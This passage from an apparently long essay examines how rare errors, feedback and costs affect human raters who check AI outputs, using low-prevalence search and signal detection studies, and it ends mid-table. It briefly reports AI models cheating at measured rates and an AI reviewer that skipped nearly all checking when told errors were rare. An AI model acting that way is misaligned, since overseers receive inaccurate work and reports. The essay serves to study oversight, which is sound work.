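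Asking the rater to name the weakest point of every output looks more promising, because the rater could no longer answer "nothing wrong" and would have to examine even a good proof closely enough to say which step is least secure. But if the rater then decides whether to approve the output, Gillies and Kosovicheva's result suggests that the reluctance to flag would return. The developer could instead send the named step to someone else to check, though this would be expensive for a good model. With an error rate of 1%, raters would name 1,000 suspect steps in 1,000 outputs, and 990 of those steps would come from correct outputs.

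The question may also be harder for a rater than for someone searching through letters. Taylor and colleagues' participants knew what the target looked like and could compare each item with it, but an error in an argument has no fixed appearance. A rater who names the clumsiest sentence may pass over a false one that reads well.

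## The case that raters without feedback do not become reluctant to flag

When targets become rare, people sometimes flag more items instead of fewer. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found this in people who judged one item at a time and never learned whether they were right. Later experiments suggest that the lack of feedback matters. If so, raters may not develop the reluctance to flag that psychologists find in the laboratory, because they also seldom learn whether their verdicts were right.

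### A category that widens as its examples become rare

In the first experiment by Levari and colleagues, 21 students judged 1,000 dots as blue or not blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 came from the blue end. This share then fell in steps to 6% for some students and stayed at 50% for the others. By the last 200 dots, the students who saw few blue dots were calling some shades blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students judged the dots as they had at the start. Levari and colleagues named the effect prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category to include borderline items as its clear examples become rare.

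The effect appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common or asked them to judge the same shade the same way throughout. A $10 prize for the five most consistent students reduced the effect but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same widening with more complex categories. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, students began to call more neutral-looking faces threatening. In the last experiment, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 short proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching.

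It is hard to tell how large these changes were in practice, because Levari and colleagues report them as regression coefficients, which do not convert into percentage points. The coefficients were 12.50 for the dots in the first experiment, 4.84 for the faces and 5.10 for the proposals, all clearly above zero. Each compares how judgements changed over the session when targets became rare with how they changed when targets stayed common. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* later tested judgements of mental illness and also found widening, but the effects were small.

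Judging the proposals is the closest of these tasks to rating AI outputs. The students read a text of about 25 words, took as long as they liked and pressed "approve" or "reject". The category also had no sharp boundary, and neither do many qualities that raters assess, such as whether an answer is misleading or unhelpful. Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, because they thought questions such as "Is this proposal acceptable?" have no objectively correct answer. Whether a sum is wrong does not depend on how many wrong sums the rater has seen, so widening should affect checks of plain fact less than judgements of quality.

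### The same task with and without feedback

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback explains why this result is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. They analysed data from 51 people who did the dot task twice, once with feedback after each answer on whether it was right and once without. Both times, blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the dots shown. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue when blue dots were rare, but without it they called more dots blue. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case, while the criterion moved in opposite directions.

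Lyu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 48 people who judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Feedback again made people more reluctant to report the rare kind. Without feedback, only people who had not yet done the version with feedback broadened what they counted as the rare kind. Those who had already done it stayed reluctant after the feedback stopped.

These results also count against slips, such as pressing the usual key too quickly, as the cause of misses in this task. When targets were rare, people with feedback sometimes missed even the clearest ones, which slips could explain. But slips should cause the same misses without feedback, and people who started without feedback did not make them.

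Lyu and colleagues suggest that people watch different things in the two situations. Take Rater A from the first section, who rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones, and suppose that the model's error rate falls from 50% to 10%:

| Error rate | Rejections per 1,000 outputs | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 228 | 16 | 144 |

Without feedback, Rater A can see only that rejections have fallen by more than half. The model may have improved, or Rater A may have become too lenient. A rater who suspects leniency will start to reject more borderline outputs. With feedback, Rater A learns how rare errors have become and that 144 of the 160 mistakes at the lower error rate are false alarms, most of which Rater A can avoid by rejecting less. Lyu and colleagues think that people who get feedback probably become more reluctant to reject outputs without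 consciously deciding to.

### Applied tasks mostly show no shift instead of a reversal

Researchers have since compared judgements with and without feedback in more realistic tasks. In most of these tasks, people without feedback did not become reluctant to flag rare targets, but they did not clearly widen the category either.

In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard. Sixteen drivers took part in each version of the experiment.

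| Feedback | Miss rate at 50% prevalence | Miss rate at 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| None after individual clips | 23.6% | 26.6% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, but each driver saw only 20 hazards at the lower prevalence, so there could still be a modest effect.

A much larger study used people who label images online, so it resembles a rating programme more closely than most laboratory work does. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 judgements from 803 users of an app that awards prizes for labelling medical images accurately. The users judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. With feedback, they were more reluctant to report a melanoma when 20% of the images showed one than when 50% did.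 Without feedback, the criterion fell from 0.34 at 50% prevalence to 0.31 at 20%, meaning users were slightly less reluctant, but the difference could easily be chance.

Expertise does not seem to alter this pattern. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, to pick out abnormal blood cells. When the abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% of the images, both groups became more reluctant to flag cells if they received feedback, though the professionals less so. Neither group's criterion changed significantly without feedback.

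Results from face matching are less consistent. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, had students decide whether a face matched the photo on an identity card. In one experiment, making mismatches rare shifted the criterion only in students who received feedback. In another, which paired the card with a selfie taken at a different time, the criterion shifted even without feedback. Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, gave people neither feedback nor any hint of how common mismatches were. Those of ordinary ability caught a larger share of the mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched than when half were.

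Even a standard letter search can produce something like widening. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference study, compared searches for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 people who received feedback missed more targets at the lower prevalence and gave up sooner on displays without a target. The 98 people without feedback showed no reliable change in misses or quitting time, but they made more false alarms when targets were rare. This suggests that feedback may affect the quitting threshold as well as the criterion.

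### Reluctance in searches without feedback

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues supports the idea that feedback contributes to reluctance, but not that reluctance requires it. Trial-by-trial feedback made the shift in the criterion larger by 0.97 in Hedges' g (b = −0.97), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be very small or very large. The estimate also comes mainly from comparing separate experiments, which differed in other ways too.

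The average shift across all the experiments was −1.80, so a difference of 0.97 implies that the average without feedback is between about −0.8 and −1.8. By this rough calculation, even the smaller figure is a large shift towards reluctance. Results from individual experiments are consistent with this. Fleck and Mitroff's participants received no feedback, yet the miss rate of those who could not correct their answers roughly tripled when tools became rare.

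People may be able to work out without feedback that targets are rare if they are sure of their answers. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe point out that someone who keeps answering "no" can conclude either that targets are rare or that they are answering "no" too often, and that a confident person has less reason to suspect the second. People are less likely to doubt their answer about a tool among toys than about a bluish-purple dot. Confidence does not explain why Cox found no rise in misses without feedback, since a T is also easy to tell from an L. But Cox's targets appeared in a fifth of the displays, so their rarity may have been less obvious than in Fleck and Mitroff's study.

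Caruso and colleagues also looked at feedback given only as a summary after a block of trials, and found no reliable effect on the criterion (b = 0.14, interval from −0.27 to 0.55). All six estimates with this kind of feedback came from a single publication, so they are weak evidence that a developer could send raters a weekly accuracy score without making them reluctant to flag errors. The road-hazard experiment adds a little support, because drivers in every version saw their overall accuracy after every 60 clips.

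### What this predicts for raters

Raters can't receive complete feedback in ordinary work. *When experience does not promote expertise* makes this point about identity checks, where nobody would need the screener if someone already knew the right answer. Similarly, a developer who knew which outputs were wrong would not need a rater's verdict on them.

If raters respond like people who did the applied tasks without feedback, their miss rate will stay roughly the same as models improve, provided that the errors don't become harder to spot. Wrong approvals would then fall almost as fast as errors. At the miss rates from the road-hazard experiment, raters without feedback would wrongly approve 118 of 1,000 outputs at a 50% error rate and about 11 at 4%. Raters with feedback would wrongly approve 91 and 16.

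If raters respond like the students who judged research proposals, they will catch more borderline errors but also reject more acceptable borderline outputs. With a good model, these extra rejections could outnumber the errors. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong and the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 4%. Raters would reject about 20 more correct outputs per 1,000, twice the number of wrong outputs. Training would then penalise the model for acceptable answers, and a developer who treated rejections as errors would underestimate how much the model had improved. Levari and colleagues suggest that institutions trying to reduce a social problem similarly fail to notice their own success, because people judge each new case against a milder set of cases.

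The false-alarm rate on a fixed set of borderline correct outputs would distinguish these possibilities. As the surrounding errors become rarer, this rate should fall if raters grow reluctant to flag, rise if their idea of an error widens, and stay the same if neither happens.

### Other ways to learn that errors are rare

The prediction depends on raters not knowing how good the model is, but they may learn this without feedback on their verdicts, for example from the model's reputation. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an earlier experiment in which Trueblood and colleagues told people the prevalence of abnormal blood cells before each block. People became reluctant to report the cells when they were rare, even without trial-by-trial feedback.

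Vaguer information has had mixed results. The students who judged dots still widened their idea of blue after hearing that blue dots would become less common. The drivers knew that hazards would be "relatively rare", but without feedback on individual clips they showed no reliable shift. In a second experiment, Davis and colleagues told people only which kind of face pair was in the majority. People missed 30% of the matching pairs when these were rare and 20% when half of the pairs matched, but they missed about 15% of the mismatched pairs whether these were rare or not. General praise for a new model may therefore affect raters less than a published error rate would, although no experiment described here compared the two directly.

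Graded tests could have a more lasting effect. Wolfe found that a block of skin images with feedback changed how users judged the next block. Users became more reluctant to report melanomas in the second block if melanomas had been rare in the first, and more willing if they had been common. The effect did not weaken over the second block or with a longer delay between blocks, which was sometimes more than a day. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next block.

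This carry-over was strong among the novices who judged blood cells. When half of the cells were abnormal and there was no feedback, those who had already done the version with feedback had a criterion of 0.89, compared with 0.04 for those who had not. A developer who trains raters on graded examples could therefore make them reluctant to flag by using a realistic share of errors, or more willing to flag by including many more errors. Feedback on seeded errors during the work might have the same effect.

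Raters also bring expectations from their own use of AI models. The medical professionals were already somewhat reluctant to report abnormal cells when they began without feedback, with a criterion of 0.37 at 50% prevalence. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe did not know how common abnormal cells were in the professionals' work, but suggest that the professionals may have been used to seeing few. Someone who uses a model every day and seldom notices a mistake may likewise expect few mistakes when they start rating it.

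That expectation could be too favourable, because people count only the errors they notice. If a model is wrong in 10% of its answers and a user misses half of those errors, the user will think about 5% are wrong. More convincing errors would lower this estimate further, even if the model made as many. A rater who relied on it could become reluctant to flag outputs even without feedback from the developer.

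## The case that raters sensibly check less as models improve

A rater who misses a larger share of errors when errors are rare may be making the best use of limited time. If a model is wrong once in a thousand answers, a rater who spends ten minutes on each answer works about 167 hours for each error the model makes. Many people would call that a waste, even though checking less raises the miss rate. On this view, a well-informed person would check less and accept the higher miss rate, and the main question is whether the rater and the developer would make the same choice.

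### The criterion that costs least

Signal detection theory gives an exact answer to how reluctant a rater should be. Landy, in a handbook chapter on the theory, derives it by comparing the expected costs of the two possible verdicts. Suppose right verdicts cost nothing, and let p be the error rate. The rater should reject an output when the chance that it is wrong, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the chance that it is correct, times the cost of a false alarm. Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the evidence: the rater's level of suspicion must be at least β times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones, where

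β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first factor is the odds that an output is correct before the rater looks at it. With equal costs, β is 1 at an error rate of 50%, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. On the normal curves of the standard model, the best criterion and the resulting miss rate are

c = ln β / d′

miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

Φ reverses z, turning a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The false-alarm rate is Φ(−c − d′/2). The table applies these formulas to a rater who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and has a d′ of 1, meaning the rater has trouble telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

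| Error rate | Best c | Miss rate | Wrong approvals per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 154 | 154 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 64% | 191 | 62 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 96% | 96 | 3 |
| 1% | 4.6 | over 99.9% | 10 | 0 |

This rater makes as few mistakes as anyone with the same ability could, yet still approves nearly everything when 10% of outputs contain errors. The odds are then nine to one that an output is correct, and the rater's evidence is rarely strong enough to outweigh them. Approving every output without reading it would produce 100 mistakes per 1,000 outputs, and judging each one carefully reduces that only to 99.

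Laboratory observers sometimes come close to this standard. Peltier and Becker's students missed 56% of targets at 10% prevalence. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion under the formulas would miss 52% of targets using the students' d′ from the 10% block, or 67% using their d′ from the 50% block. But at 90% prevalence the best c was about −1.5 and theirs was only −0.2, so they were much less ready to report a target than the odds justified. The formulas describe what would be best, and people may come near the best criterion in one condition for other reasons.

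### Wrong approvals can rise before they fall

Wrong approvals in the table rise at first as the error rate falls. When the error rate drops from 50% to 30%, the number of errors falls by two fifths, but the miss rate doubles. Wrong approvals peak at about 192 per 1,000 outputs, when a third of the outputs are wrong. So a developer could improve a model, employ raters who respond perfectly to the improvement, and still find more bad outputs among the approved ones.

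The rise depends on the rater being poor at the task. With a d′ of 2, the corresponding figures are 79, 85, 54 and 9, so the increase almost disappears. Raters are most likely to discriminate poorly when the model's errors are convincing, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

The rise also can't last, whatever causes the misses, because a rater can't miss more than all of the errors. If the old model had an error rate of p₁ and raters missed a share m₁ of its errors, the old number of wrong approvals was 1,000 × p₁ × m₁. A new model with an error rate of p₂ produces at most 1,000 × p₂, even if raters approve everything. Wrong approvals must therefore be fewer than before once

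p₂ < p₁ × m₁

For the rater in the table, with a starting error rate of 50%, this point is 50% × 31%, or about 15%. Wrong approvals could therefore rise at an error rate of 30%, which is above this point, but had to fall at 10%, which is below it.

Gray Swan's cheating rates illustrate the bound for real models. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% is 29% of Opus 5's rate of 14.1%. If the people checking the logs had missed more than 29% of the cheating by Opus 5, they would approve fewer bad runs after the upgrade, even if they then missed all the cheating. If they had missed only 10%, they could approve more bad runs than before.

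At the miss rates from the 2005 tool search, wrong approvals fall from 35 per 1,000 at 50% prevalence to 16 at 10% and 3 at 1%. They more than halve by 10% prevalence, although a fall below 35 is guaranteed only below 3.5%, where even missing every error would produce fewer than 35 wrong approvals. From 50% to 1% prevalence, errors fall fiftyfold but wrong approvals fall only about twelvefold, because the volunteers missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare. Had they kept missing 7%, as they did at 50% prevalence, they would have missed 0.7 targets per 1,000 at 1% prevalence instead of 3.

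### How long to keep checking

The criterion decides what to do with the evidence, but a rater also chooses how much evidence to collect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how much time AI saves, models this choice with search theory that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. In the model, a reviewer receives a draft with at most one error that matters and decides in advance how many minutes to spend on it. As long as an error remains unfound, each further minute has the same chance of revealing it. The chance of having found an error that is there after V minutes is then

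1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error. The reviewer fixes any error found, at the cost of some repair time, and an error that escapes costs much more time later on.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. The saving is the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error, times the chance of finding it in that minute (1/κ), times the difference between the cost of an escape and the cost of a repair. The reviewer should therefore stop when the chance of an unfound error has dropped to

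κ / (cost of an escape − cost of a repair)

This threshold doesn't depend on the model's error rate. A reviewer who knows the error rate will spend less time checking a better model's drafts, but will stop at the same remaining risk as with a worse model. If the model's error rate is below the threshold, checking isn't worthwhile.

Lijo's example assumes that an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if it escapes. The threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The rest follows from the formulas:

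| Error rate | Minutes of checking | Miss rate | Wrong approvals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 3% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 | 28% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 5 |

The miss rate climbs from 3% to 85% even though the reviewer's ability doesn't decline. Until the model passes the threshold, improving it saves the reviewer time but doesn't change the number of errors the reviewer misses. Each tenfold drop in the error rate saves another 11.5 minutes, as long as the model is still worth checking afterwards.

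The 2005 volunteers' misses rose less steeply than this as targets became rarer. A threshold of 3.5% fits their 7% miss rate when half of the displays had a tool. With that threshold, the model predicts miss rates of 35% at 10% prevalence and 100% at 1%, but Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found 16% and 30%. Either the volunteers looked harder for rare targets than is optimal under the model, or finding a target mattered more to them when targets were rare.

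The threshold rises with κ, so reviewers have reason to check less thoroughly when errors are harder to find. If a better model's remaining errors took ten minutes to find instead of five, the threshold would double to 1.7%. A well-informed reviewer would then let through 17 errors per 1,000 instead of 8.5, as long as the error rate was above 1.7%. Making outputs easier to check, for example by having the model cite its sources, would lower κ and justify more thorough checking.

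### What happens when the reviewer trusts the model too much

The reviewer in the table knows the true error rate. A reviewer who underestimates it tenfold will check for 11.5 minutes less and let through ten times as many errors, as long as the believed rate is still above the threshold. At a true error rate of 30%, this reviewer makes 85 wrong approvals per 1,000 instead of 8.5. Lijo calculates that the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, including repairs not made, but loses 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors.

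Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is wastes about seven minutes per draft, because they spend longer checking but let fewer errors through. A reviewer who is unsure how good a model is should therefore lean toward distrusting it.

Small misjudgements of the error rate matter less. In Lijo's example, a user who notices only half of a model's errors would think the error rate is 5% when it is 10%. That user would let through 17 errors per 1,000 instead of 8.5, for a net loss of about 1.5 minutes per draft.

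A reviewer has to check many outputs to establish that a model is good enough to leave unchecked. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer needs to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A rater who stops checking after a few dozen clean outputs is guessing that the model is good enough, even if the guess turns out to be right.

### How much depends on the detection curve

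The constant number of escapes follows from the assumption that each further minute has the same chance of revealing an unfound error. Lijo tried two other curves from the Weibull family, one in which this chance falls with time and one in which it rises. On both, the number of escapes changed with the error rate. Solving the model for the same costs shows how large the change can be:

| Chance of finding the error in the next minute | Wrong approvals per 1,000 at a 30% error rate | At a 3% error rate |
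|---|---|---|
| Falls the longer the reviewer looks (shape 0.5) | 36 | 14 |
| Stays the same | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Rises the longer the reviewer looks (shape 2) | 1.9 | 2.7 |

When outputs contain both obvious and obscure errors, the chance of finding an error may fall as checking continues, because the rater finds the obvious ones first. The chance may rise for a difficult proof, since the rater has to understand the argument before finding anything wrong with it. So even well-informed raters could let through fewer errors as models improve, the same number, or slightly more, depending on the material.

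Letting the reviewer stop at the first error found makes a smaller change. Escapes are then 0.60% at an error rate of 30%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%, so slightly more errors get through as models improve. The effect of over-trust is more robust because it holds for any detection curve. A reviewer who believes the error rate is lower spends no more time checking and lets through at least as many errors.

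The model also leaves out false alarms. A rater who spends longer on a correct output has more chances to wrongly find fault with it, which would be another reason to check the outputs of good AI models less.

### An AI reviewer that checked everything or nothing

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, not on people. The reviewer received one-page briefs with nine figures taken from three companies' financial filings, and each brief contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up any line in the filings. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error (27 minutes / 600 minutes).

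When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine lines. At 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it always checked everything. The smooth reduction in checking that the model predicts appeared only in the average across reviews.

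In the over-trust test, 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this, it checked every brief to some extent and let no errors through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs had a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in escaped errors, using the time values in the instructions. A warning to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

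Reduced effort explained all of the missed errors. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. In Godwin and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, people looked at rare targets and still dismissed them. But a lookup gives a clear answer, whereas a rater who examines a doubtful step in a proof may still have to judge whether it is correct.

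An AI reviewer doing the sums in its instructions is weak evidence that people weigh costs in the same way. The experiment also can't show what happens to misses when errors are rare, because only one brief was wrong at the 5% error rate and none were at 2%. It does show that the reviewer got worse solely because it believed errors were rare.

### Costs to the rater and costs to the developer

The case for checking less depends on what raters are assumed to lose by checking and by missing errors. Lijo's model treats the ten hours lost to an escaped error as the reviewer's own, although Lijo notes that someone else often loses them. Checking always takes a rater's time, but approving a wrong output usually has no consequences for the rater unless somebody finds out.

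Suppose that in the same example the rater loses only one hour from a miss, perhaps through a small chance of losing the job, and that explaining a rejection takes ten minutes. The rater's threshold is then 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%, instead of 0.85%. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, this rater has no reason to check and would approve all 100 errors per 1,000. Someone who bore the full loss from a miss would let through 8.5. If the rater lost less than ten minutes from a miss, checking would never be worthwhile, however bad the model was.

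So a rater may respond sensibly to the terms of the job and still serve the developer badly. Paying per output makes this worse, since every minute of checking lowers the rater's hourly earnings. Harsh penalties for missed errors could cause the opposite problem by leading raters to reject anything doubtful.

Even a rater who wants to avoid mistakes as much as the developer does may use the wrong criterion for training. On the standard model, the reward gap between correct and wrong outputs (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) is largest when the criterion, c, is 0, whatever the error rate. A rater with a d′ of 2 who minimises the total number of mistakes would use a c of 0 at an error rate of 50%, giving a gap of 0.68. At an error rate of 1%, the same rater would use a c of 2.3 and the gap would shrink to about 0.10, so the AI model would lose only about a seventh as much reward for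 each remaining error.

The criterion that gives the widest gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate isn't always the one the developer needs. At an error rate of 1%, a rater with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 would correctly reject about 8 outputs per 1,000 and wrongly reject 157, so only about one rejection in 20 would be right. A reward model could average out some of this noise if the false alarms were random, but if raters tended to reject the same unusual but correct answers, it would learn to penalize them. A developer who used the verdicts to decide which answers to show customers would also throw away many good ones, so the best criterion for training can be a poor one for filtering outputs.

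### Putting a higher price on misses

A developer who wants raters to flag more readily can make misses more expensive for them. Landy shows that rarity and costs have separate effects on the best criterion, which add together:

c = (1/d′) × [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the odds that an output is correct rise from 9 to 99. Making a miss 11 times as expensive compared with a false alarm cancels this out exactly. Here is how the price of a miss changes the best verdicts of a rater with a d′ of 2 at an error rate of 1%:

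| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Wrong approvals per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 16 |
| 99 | 0 | 1.6 | 157 |

Raising the penalty for a wrong approval from 1 to 10 prevents about three wrong approvals and adds 15 false alarms. Raising it from 10 to 99 prevents four more and adds about 140 false alarms. A higher penalty makes the rater more willing to flag outputs, but no better at telling wrong ones from correct ones. It may also lead the rater to check for longer, which could improve the evidence, but this formula doesn't include that effect.

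Baggage screeners and radiologists face the same conflict. Landy points out that screeners have reason to set a low criterion for reporting a bomb, because missing one is so harmful, but also reason to set a high one, because bombs are rare. The chapter cites the 2007 luggage experiments by Wolfe and colleagues as evidence that people are badly equipped to find the best criterion when the chance of a target is far from 50:50.

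Research on rewards gives mixed evidence on whether people adjust. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) varied how often a familiar target appeared in a cluttered scene and how much people gained or lost by detecting or missing it. People detected a smaller share of targets when they were rare, but larger rewards for detection restored their performance. A model in which people maximise expected reward predicted their behaviour at every combination of rarity and reward, once it allowed for a reward's subjective value not rising in proportion to its size. People also learned the best strategy quickly.

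Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found a weaker effect and cite two other studies, by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist, that conflict with the 2009 result. In their online experiments, each with 36 participants, people kept three possible targets in mind and searched under a time limit. Some targets appeared more often than others. When the rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. The points only earned entries to a £25 lottery, so larger sums might have had a stronger effect. The experiments also tested the rarity of one kind of target relative to others, which differs from errors becoming rare overall.

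Research on automation casts further doubt on whether people reduce checking by the right amount. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a cost model for people who run several tasks in a flight simulator, one of them automated. In this model, the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is, yet people with constantly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. Lijo's model instead implies that monitoring should depend on reliability. Which model is closer to rating depends on the costs in a particular job, but the simulator result is a reason not to assume that reduced checking is efficient.

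The closest evidence about people using AI is also ambiguous. Lijo reanalysed an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those also given an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged its reliability correctly but seen little reason to check, because a wrong answer in an experiment harms no client. The time saved outweighed the extra errors only if correcting a wrong answer would take less than about 48 minutes.

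An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the penalty for a miss while keeping the outputs and the error rate the same. If raters check less because checking isn't worth the effort, a higher penalty should make them spend longer on each output and catch more errors. If they stop early out of habit, the penalty should make little difference. Telling half the raters the true error rate would show how much of the remaining shortfall in checking comes from trusting the model too much.

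## Whether trained screeners and radiologists miss more at real-world rates

Most of the experiments described so far used volunteers who risked nothing by missing a target. Developers pay raters and may keep them on the same task for months, so in some ways raters are more like radiologists and airport officers than like those volunteers. If training and responsibility protect professionals from the low-prevalence effect, they might protect raters too.

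### Radiologists whose measured accuracy did not change

The main evidence that training protects against the low-prevalence effect comes from a laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues (2003). Radiologists read sets of chest images in which between 2% and 28% were abnormal, and prevalence had no significant effect on their accuracy. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) point out in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that the study's measure of accuracy could have missed a change in how readily radiologists called an image abnormal.

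They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A reader rates how suspicious each image looks, and the researcher plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off on the rating scale. The area under the resulting curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

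The area depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose a reader rates three abnormal images 90, 70 and 55 and three normal ones 60, 30 and 20. The abnormal image has the higher rating in eight of the nine abnormal-normal pairs, so the area is 0.89. If the reader recalls every patient rated 50 or above, there are no misses and one false alarm. Now suppose abnormal images become rare, and the reader grows more doubtful and lowers every rating by 15 points. The order and the area stay the same, but the reader now misses one abnormal image and raises no false alarms.

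Raters A and B from the first section would both have an area under the curve of 0.92, although B misses about three times as many errors. If rarity changed only the criterion, Wolfe and Horowitz would therefore predict the same area at every prevalence. An unchanged area is evidence against a loss of ability, but it doesn't measure how many abnormal images the radiologists would have missed in practice.

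In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalyzed the earlier data and found that prevalence had affected the radiologists' confidence ratings. Evans and colleagues consider the change consistent with a shift in the criterion. The study that seemed to show that radiologists were immune to the prevalence effect may therefore contain it, though a change in ratings is less direct evidence than a count of misses.

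In older studies of lung cancer, radiologists' measured sensitivity (d′) was higher when disease was rare. Kundel (2000), in *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability*, compared 12 studies with between 0.9 and 476 cancers per 1,000 cases and found a d′ of 3.9 at low prevalence and 1.4 at high prevalence. Kundel suggested that readers had become more reluctant to report a cancer when disease was rare. This reluctance can raise d′ without any gain in ability, as it probably did in Peltier and Becker's letter search.

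Reluctance can't explain all of Kundel's gap, however. With the slope of 0.6 that Kundel proposed, a fall in the false-alarm rate from 16% to 0.1% would raise d′ by about 0.8, a third of the difference between 1.4 and 3.9. The rest presumably reflects differences between the studies, such as how visible the cancers were, so comparing separate studies is a poor way to judge how rarity affects readers.

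Another experiment changed what radiologists expected and kept the images the same. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues asked 22 experienced radiologists to read the same 30 chest images twice. Half of the images were abnormal, but before most readings they told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal ones. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a trade news report, Reed and colleagues found no evidence that these expectations affected the radiologists' skill at interpreting the images.

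The study by Reed and colleagues is weak evidence about rare disease, because the lowest prevalence the radiologists were told was 9 in 30, or 30%, and each of the three groups had only about seven people. The study also relied on ROC analysis, which can miss a change in how readily radiologists call an image abnormal. Reed and colleagues concluded that researchers could safely test radiologists on sets with many abnormal images to get more information from each hour of reading. That is reasonable for measuring how well radiologists tell abnormal images from normal ones, but not for predicting their miss rate at work.

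### Known cancers in ordinary screening

Misses on the job are hard to study because most go unnoticed at the time. Wolfe notes that when a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient may leave the clinic and the researcher may never see them again. Cancers are also rare, at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America, so a radiologist would have to read about 14,000 mammograms to see 50 cancers.

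Evans and colleagues avoided both problems by adding known cases to real work. They chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and records, and added them to a large hospital's screening workload over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen specialist radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience read the cases, with each case going to only one of them. They had agreed to be in the study, but none reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the cancer rate was 50%.

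| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
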